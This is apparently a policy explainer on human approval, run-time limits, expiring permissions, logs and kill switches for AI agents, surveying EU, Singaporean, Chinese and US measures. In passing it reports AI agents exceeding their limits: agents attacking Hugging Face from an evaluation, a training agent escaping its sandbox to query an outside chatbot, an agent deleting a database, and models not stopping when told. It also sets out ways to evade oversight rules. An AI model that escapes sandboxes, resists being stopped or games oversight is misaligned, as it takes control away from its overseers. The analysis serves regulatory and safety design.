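An invented example shows how liability and common rules change the incentives. Suppose reviewing agents' work costs a firm $1 million a year and prevents $3 million of harm. Without the reviews, the firm would bear $0.5 million of that harm, and its customers and others would bear the rest. A rival that skips reviews can undercut the firm and take another $1 million from it.

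| Situation | Cost to the firm of reviewing | Harm it would otherwise pay for | Would it review by choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, and the rival skips reviews | $2 million | $0.5 million | No |
| A rule makes both firms review | $1 million | $0.5 million | No, but it has to |
| No rule, but each firm is liable for all harm | At most $2 million | $3 million | Yes |

The common rule removes the rival's advantage. Other people are $2.5 million better off than if neither firm reviewed, but each firm is still $0.5 million worse off, so firms might oppose the rule. Making firms fully liable for the harm their agents cause achieves the same result without anyone specifying when to review. Liability works badly when the firm can't afford to pay, or when victims can't trace the harm to an agent. The mother and daughter, for example, might never learn why one of their accounts disappeared.

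Cautious providers could also win customers by earning their trust. When Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic extended their agents' running time in August, each also added a trust prompt to control what the agent could do. This suggests they expect customers to want control. It doesn't show that customers would accept delays in return for that control, or that they could tell which providers are careful.

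AI companies see some need for common rules. In its September report, OpenAI argued that it and other companies should have to track publicly how far AI is speeding up AI development. On the same day, its chief scientist wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that OpenAI had launched a new model three days earlier. The warning was about developing models, not using agents, but the episode illustrates why companies that favour restraint may not practise it alone.

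### Who would pay

The FAA could estimate the cost of its aircraft power-downs at $85 each because every airline would do the same hour's work. The cost of required stops for agents would vary between operators. A large company could spread the cost of an approval system over thousands of agents, while a theatre would pay for a system it used a few times a month.

Night cover would be the most unequal cost for large and small organisations. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes at least four full-time employees, before holidays and illness. A bank might already have such a team, which could watch hundreds of agents. The theatre would have to hire four people to supervise one agent, so in practice its agent would wait until morning. The Rundown AI describes a similar difficulty for smaller research organisations, which must pay for repeated runs and provide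 enough human oversight to make agents useful.

Exempting small actions would fit the risk better than exempting small businesses, because a wrong email to 900 subscribers does as much harm from a small theatre as from a large one. A business of any size could then send ten receipts without approval but would need approval to email 900 people.

The cost also depends on who has to build the controls. If the law required agents' providers to supply a working approval screen and a log, they would build these once and spread the cost across all their customers. The theatre would still pay for the manager's time, but not for software engineering.

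Reviewing agents' work can also take time from people who never chose to use an agent. Anyone can have an agent submit changes to a public software project, and the project's maintainers, often volunteers, then have to read them. GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million of these pull requests a month by June 2026, though many were inside companies. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on code written by people. He and colleagues found no such increase at the company they studied, so the extra work may depend on who submits the code and how well they check it first. Requiring the agent's owner to review each change before submitting it would move some of the work back to the person who benefits.

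## What does the law require, and could required stops be enforced?

As of December 2026, no major AI law makes an agent stop after a set number of hours. The EU has adopted a rule that people must be able to interrupt certain AI systems, but it doesn't apply yet. Singapore and China have published guidance on when an agent needs a person's approval. The US Congress has considered several bills on shutting AI down or keeping track of agents, but has passed none. The closest thing to a scheduled stop in current law is a rule for companion chatbots, which requires only a reminder.

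### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design those systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. An overseer must be able to spot malfunctions, override the system's output, and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 14 does not set times at which the system must be stopped.

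The EU AI Act contains one compulsory sign-off, an action-triggered stop that applies only to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have each confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed that date. The article will now apply to those uses from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts, the date is August 2, 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes.

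Most office agents will probably fall outside Article 14 even then. Copying a theatre's subscriber records, for example, isn't on the list of sensitive uses. If the theatre had an agent sift job applications, the rule would apply even if somebody checked the agent's choices. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat human oversight as a duty that comes with the high-risk label, so it doesn't exempt a system from that label, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. The draft also assesses agentic systems as a whole, so dividing the sifting among several agents might not avoid the rule either.

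The European Commission says its views on agents in general are preliminary. It notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards classifying it as a model with "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties to manage that risk. Those duties apply to a company like OpenAI and don't determine when the theatre must stop its agent.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. An agent that keeps rewriting its persistent memory might be an example. The paper advises providers to start by listing every external action the agent can take, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. That list would also be a good basis for choosing which actions should trigger a stop.

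EU data protection law already gives people some protection against fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. A person can often have a human review such a decision, but only after it is made and only on request. The mother and daughter would first have to discover that an agent had merged their theatre accounts, and the effects may not be serious enough for the law to apply.

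### Guidance in Singapore and China

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and recommends that organisations choose points at which an agent needs a person's approval, especially before actions that are high-stakes or hard to undo, such as deleting data or making a payment. Unusual behaviour by the agent can also be a reason to ask for approval. The framework warns about automation bias and suggests regularly checking whether human oversight works.

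These are action-triggered and condition-triggered stops, similar to those in the principles that researchers and developers agreed on in Singapore that May. A theatre following the framework would approve the email to 900 subscribers but could let the agent copy records for 32 hours.

China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, deal mainly with content that services produce for the public. In May 2026, Chinese regulators issued policy guidance on agents. It distinguishes between decisions that only the user may make, decisions an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make by itself. Here again, human involvement depends on the kind of decision, not on how long the agent has been working.

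### Bills in the US Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to be able to halt a model's output, cut off users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. It would not require scheduled stops, so a company could let its agents run for a year as long as it was able to halt them.

If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a serious incident had occurred, they could order a company to use these powers. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then check by audit or inspection. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer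 within five days, the request would fail.

The bill covers companies that offer AI as a service and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Developing the AI must also have taken more than $100 million of computing power. A company that only publishes models for others to download would fall outside the initial definition, as would a theatre that ran one of those models. The government would update the definitions every year, though, and would have to consider how companies distribute their models.

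Under the bill, an incident counts only if it happens outside "structured testing", which could be a significant gap. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill on July 23, days after the attack on Hugging Face came to light. OpenAI's agents began that attack during an internal evaluation. A company could argue that such an attack was part of a test. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment.

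Other proposals focus more on identifying agents than on stopping them. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for finding, verifying, monitoring and controlling agents. One sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, compares this to giving every agent a driver's licence. The other, Mike Lawler, criticised state moratoriums on building AI infrastructure by saying that "a pause is not a safeguard". His remark also applies to an agent that stops for the night without anyone reading its work.

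Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is still a draft. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, it would create a federal registry of trusted agents and make agents act more like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. That duty might give a user grounds to complain about an agent that bought the wrong ticket, but it wouldn't require the agent to pause.

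None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) found little movement on federal standards by mid-November. In September, the Senate blocked another shutdown bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

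### Who may stop an agent, and when

Even without a kill-switch law, the US government has already shut off widely used models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power here but no coherent legal standard for using it.

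In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) object that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off, and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who would give the order, since it names the official and provides for court review. It is flexible about what would be shut off, letting the Secretary order anything from suspending one account to shutting down a model, provided the response is proportionate.

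Their objection is strongest on the third question. Under the bill, a "loss-of-control scenario" includes an AI system pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The definition sets no minimum amount of harm, so the theatre's agent might qualify when it logs in with an administrator's password at three in the morning. Nobody expects Homeland Security to intervene over that, but a company couldn't tell from the definition which incidents would lead to an order. Thousands of businesses could lose their agents in the middle of a job because of an incident at one of them.

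Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates objects to kill switches. Giella reports that he argues AI can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that he would prefer mandatory monitoring. This is a good point in the theatre's case, because the manager could have stopped the agent at any time on Monday but didn't know there was a reason to. It is less convincing as an argument against kill switches, because a monitor's alert is useful only if somebody can act on it.

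### Reminders every few hours

A few governments require companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, to give users reminders at set intervals. Since November 5, 2025, New York has required these chatbots to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. California's law, in force since January 1, 2026, also requires a reminder every three hours, but only for users the company knows are minors. The reminder must say that the chatbot isn't human and suggest a break. China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, require a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

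A reminder doesn't stop the chatbot, which doesn't need an answer, and the user can dismiss the message and carry on. These laws also protect a user who is present from growing too attached to the chatbot or losing track of time, whereas an agent mainly needs supervision when its user is absent. A message at midnight saying "your agent has been running for fifteen hours" wouldn't interrupt the merging, and the theatre's manager would probably be asleep.

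New York and California also exclude most software for work, such as productivity tools. Legislators could borrow the idea of a fixed interval from these laws, but would get little help defining when an agent's run begins and ends. In a conversation, both sides send messages, whereas the theatre's agent can work for 32 hours after receiving a single message.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Closest it comes to a stop |
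|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | People must be able to interrupt high-risk systems |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Approval before important actions |
| China's guidance on agents | Policy guidance | Some decisions need the user |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Large companies must be able to stop their models |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed | Standards for cutting off an agent's access |
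| AI AGENT Act | Draft | None; a registry and duties to users |
| New York's companion chatbot law | In force | Reminder every three hours |
| California's companion chatbot law | In force | Reminder every three hours for known minors |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force | Reminder after two hours |

### A one-sentence rule and how to get round it

Suppose a legislature went further and passed this rule: "No business may run an AI agent for more than eight hours without a person's approval." A business could get round this rule in several ways, even though it sounds clear.

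The first difficulty is defining a single run. If a run ends whenever a person sends the agent a message, an employee could restart the time limit just by asking "How's it going?" If the law counts only the time the model spends producing text, an agent that mostly waits for slow programs could work for days before it had to stop. Time since the start of the job is easier to measure, but people could disagree about whether "now do the January records" starts a new job or continues the old one.

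The business could also set the harness to end the run after seven hours and 59 minutes and start another a second later. If legislators responded by requiring an hour's gap between runs, the theatre's job would take longer, but the gap wouldn't give anybody a reason to look at the merged records.

An agent could stay under the eight-hour limit by sharing its work with others. If ten agents split the theatre's records equally, they would finish in a little over three hours. None would come near the limit, and all ten would apply the same bad rule. The law could instead count the agents' combined hours. Ten agents would then reach eight hours in 48 minutes, so the manager would have to approve the theatre's job three times in one morning. A company running 100 agents at once would need an approval about every five minutes.

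Agents keep state in files, so a new agent could work out where to continue from a to-do list, a half-finished script or a partly filled database. The law could perhaps allow a restart only if the new agent knew nothing of the old one's work, but it would then have to ban these files. That would mean banning saved work, and it would destroy the corrections and prohibitions that make a restart safer.

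The manager could easily fake approval by pressing "approve" every eight hours without reading anything, or by writing a short script to press it. A law could require a "meaningful" review, but an inspector would then have to judge what the manager had been thinking. Green's criticism of oversight laws applies here, because the theatre would have a signature for every run but its subscribers might be no safer.

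Finally, the business could download an open-weight model and run it on its own computer. No provider would then count the hours, and whoever controls the harness could delete the timer, just as they could delete Zittrain's step limit. A malicious owner would do this, though an ordinary theatre probably wouldn't bother.

### Limiting permission instead of running time

Most of these tricks work because the rule limits a process, which is easy to stop, copy and restart. A stronger rule would limit the agent's permissions: "An AI agent's permission to send messages, spend money or change records expires after 24 hours unless a named person who has checked a sample of its work renews it."

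To send emails, the theatre's agent needs an access key, a code that the email service accepts. The service could make the key expire at nine on Tuesday morning. Restarting the agent, passing the key to ten helpers or leaving notes in a file wouldn't extend it. An open-weight model on the theatre's own computer would need the key too. The service could enforce the expiry without checking which model is running or when its run began.

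| Way round the rule | Eight-hour limit on a run | Permission that expires |
|---|---|---|
| Restart at once | Works | Fails |
| Hand the work to other agents | Works | Fails if they need the same key |
| Keep the state in files | Works | Fails |
| Approve without reading | Works | Works, unless someone tests the reviewer |
| Run an open-weight model | Works | Fails at outside services, works on the business's own systems |
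| Log in as a person | Works if nobody notices the agent | Works |

The last two rows matter for the theatre. It controls its own subscriber database, so it could issue a key that never expires, and the agent could keep merging. The agent could also use the administrator's password, and the database would treat the agent as the administrator. An expiry rule is therefore more effective when an agent uses an outside company's systems, such as a bank's or an email provider's, than when it uses those of the business that runs it.

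The rule exempts any agent that only reads, so a personal agent could search for apartments all month without asking for approval. But a 24-hour interval is as arbitrary as an eight-hour one, so a legislature would do better to let a regulator set different intervals for different kinds of permission.

### What logs, identifiers and audits could show

Inspectors would need evidence that a required review took place. A log can record when an agent started and stopped, what it did, who approved it, and how long the approver took. If a manager approved 312 merges within four seconds of receiving the request, they didn't read them. Taking ten minutes is much weaker evidence that they did, because they may have spent most of that time on other work.

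For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require automatic logs, which organisations using the systems will generally have to keep for at least six months. An agent's operator has a motive to alter its own log, so records held by someone else are valuable. If the email provider's records show 900 messages sent at four on Tuesday and the theatre's log contains no approval, an inspector can ask whether anyone approved them.

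Agent identifiers would connect these records. If every agent carried a code naming its owner and the agent that started it, the email provider could recognise ten helpers as parts of one job and apply a single limit to them all. A registry like the one in Warner's draft could show who was responsible when something went wrong. But identifiers only work if agents present them. An agent that works through its user's own browser and accounts may look like the user, and an agent built to deceive would leave its code out.

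Auditors can test things that logs don't show. They could plant errors in the material the manager reviews and count how many the manager catches, or order a halt without warning and time it. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for audits, on-site inspections and forensic reviews, but only after an emergency order. A company might therefore not discover that its switch was faulty until it needed to use it. Regular drills would be an inexpensive way to find such faults earlier.

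Inspecting every small business is not realistic, and rare inspections deter businesses only if the fines are very large. If ten minutes of the manager's time costs $5, skipping a daily review saves the theatre about $1,800 a year. If inspectors visited one business in 100 each year and always found the breach, the fine would have to exceed $180,000 to outweigh those savings on average. No legislature would set a fine that large for a small theatre that missed its reviews. It would be easier to require the few dozen companies that sell agents, email and payments to build the expiry into their services, and to inspect those companies.

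### What halting an agent takes

OpenAI has described how it stops its own agents. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, 2026, sets out the company's safeguards at each stage from training to release, and *Control Room* explains the off switch for research. Control Room connects every research job that runs a model. Once somebody decides to stop or pause a job, the model's output ends within 35 seconds.

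日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that the stop happens in the system that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no off switch. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because that system briefly stores the results of its permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. If Control Room itself breaks down, the models' output also stops. This is the right design, because a broken switch halts the agents instead of leaving them unsupervised.

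A 35-second delay is short enough to contain a bad merging rule, but not every accident. An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. At Knight Capital's average rate of loss, the same delay would cost about $6 million.

Deciding to stop can also take much longer than stopping. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training found a flaw in its isolated environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. The job ended about two and a half hours after detection. An off switch that takes 35 seconds wouldn't have saved much of that time if people spent most of it working out what had happened.

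OpenAI now stops a research job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company also halts any flagged process unless somebody clears the alert as false within 30 minutes. Under that rule, the September job would have ended about two hours sooner. The theatre could use the same rule at night. If its monitor flagged the administrator's login at 3 a.m. and the manager didn't answer by 3:30, the agent would stop until morning.

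These controls apply to OpenAI's research, and the 35-second figure doesn't show how quickly the company could stop a customer's agent. Beyond a single company, the first problem is finding who can carry out the right stop. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a stop can happen at many levels, from disconnecting a chip to blocking a network address, and that different organisations control different levels. Officials would have to find the source of the incident, choose the least disruptive stop that would work, contact whoever controlled it, and verify the result.

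To stop the theatre's agent, the model's provider could suspend one account, and the email service could cancel one key. Cutting power to the data centre would also work, but it would stop thousands of unrelated jobs. If the theatre ran an open-weight model in its own office, the provider could not stop it, and somebody might have to go in and turn off the computer. If an agent had escaped to other companies' machines, several of those companies might have to act together. Models do not always stop when told to, so a reliable stop has to work without the agent's cooperation.

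A halt also has to leave the agent's unfinished work in good order. Stopping a model's output doesn't stop a program that the agent has already started. If the theatre's agent had launched a script to merge 5,000 records, the script would keep running after the model stopped, and any queued emails would still go out. Refineries and chemical plants have automatic shutdown systems, and their engineers decide in advance which valves should close. The theatre would need a similar plan, probably one that ends running scripts, holds queued emails and cancels the agent's keys, while keeping the log and the last good copy of the database.
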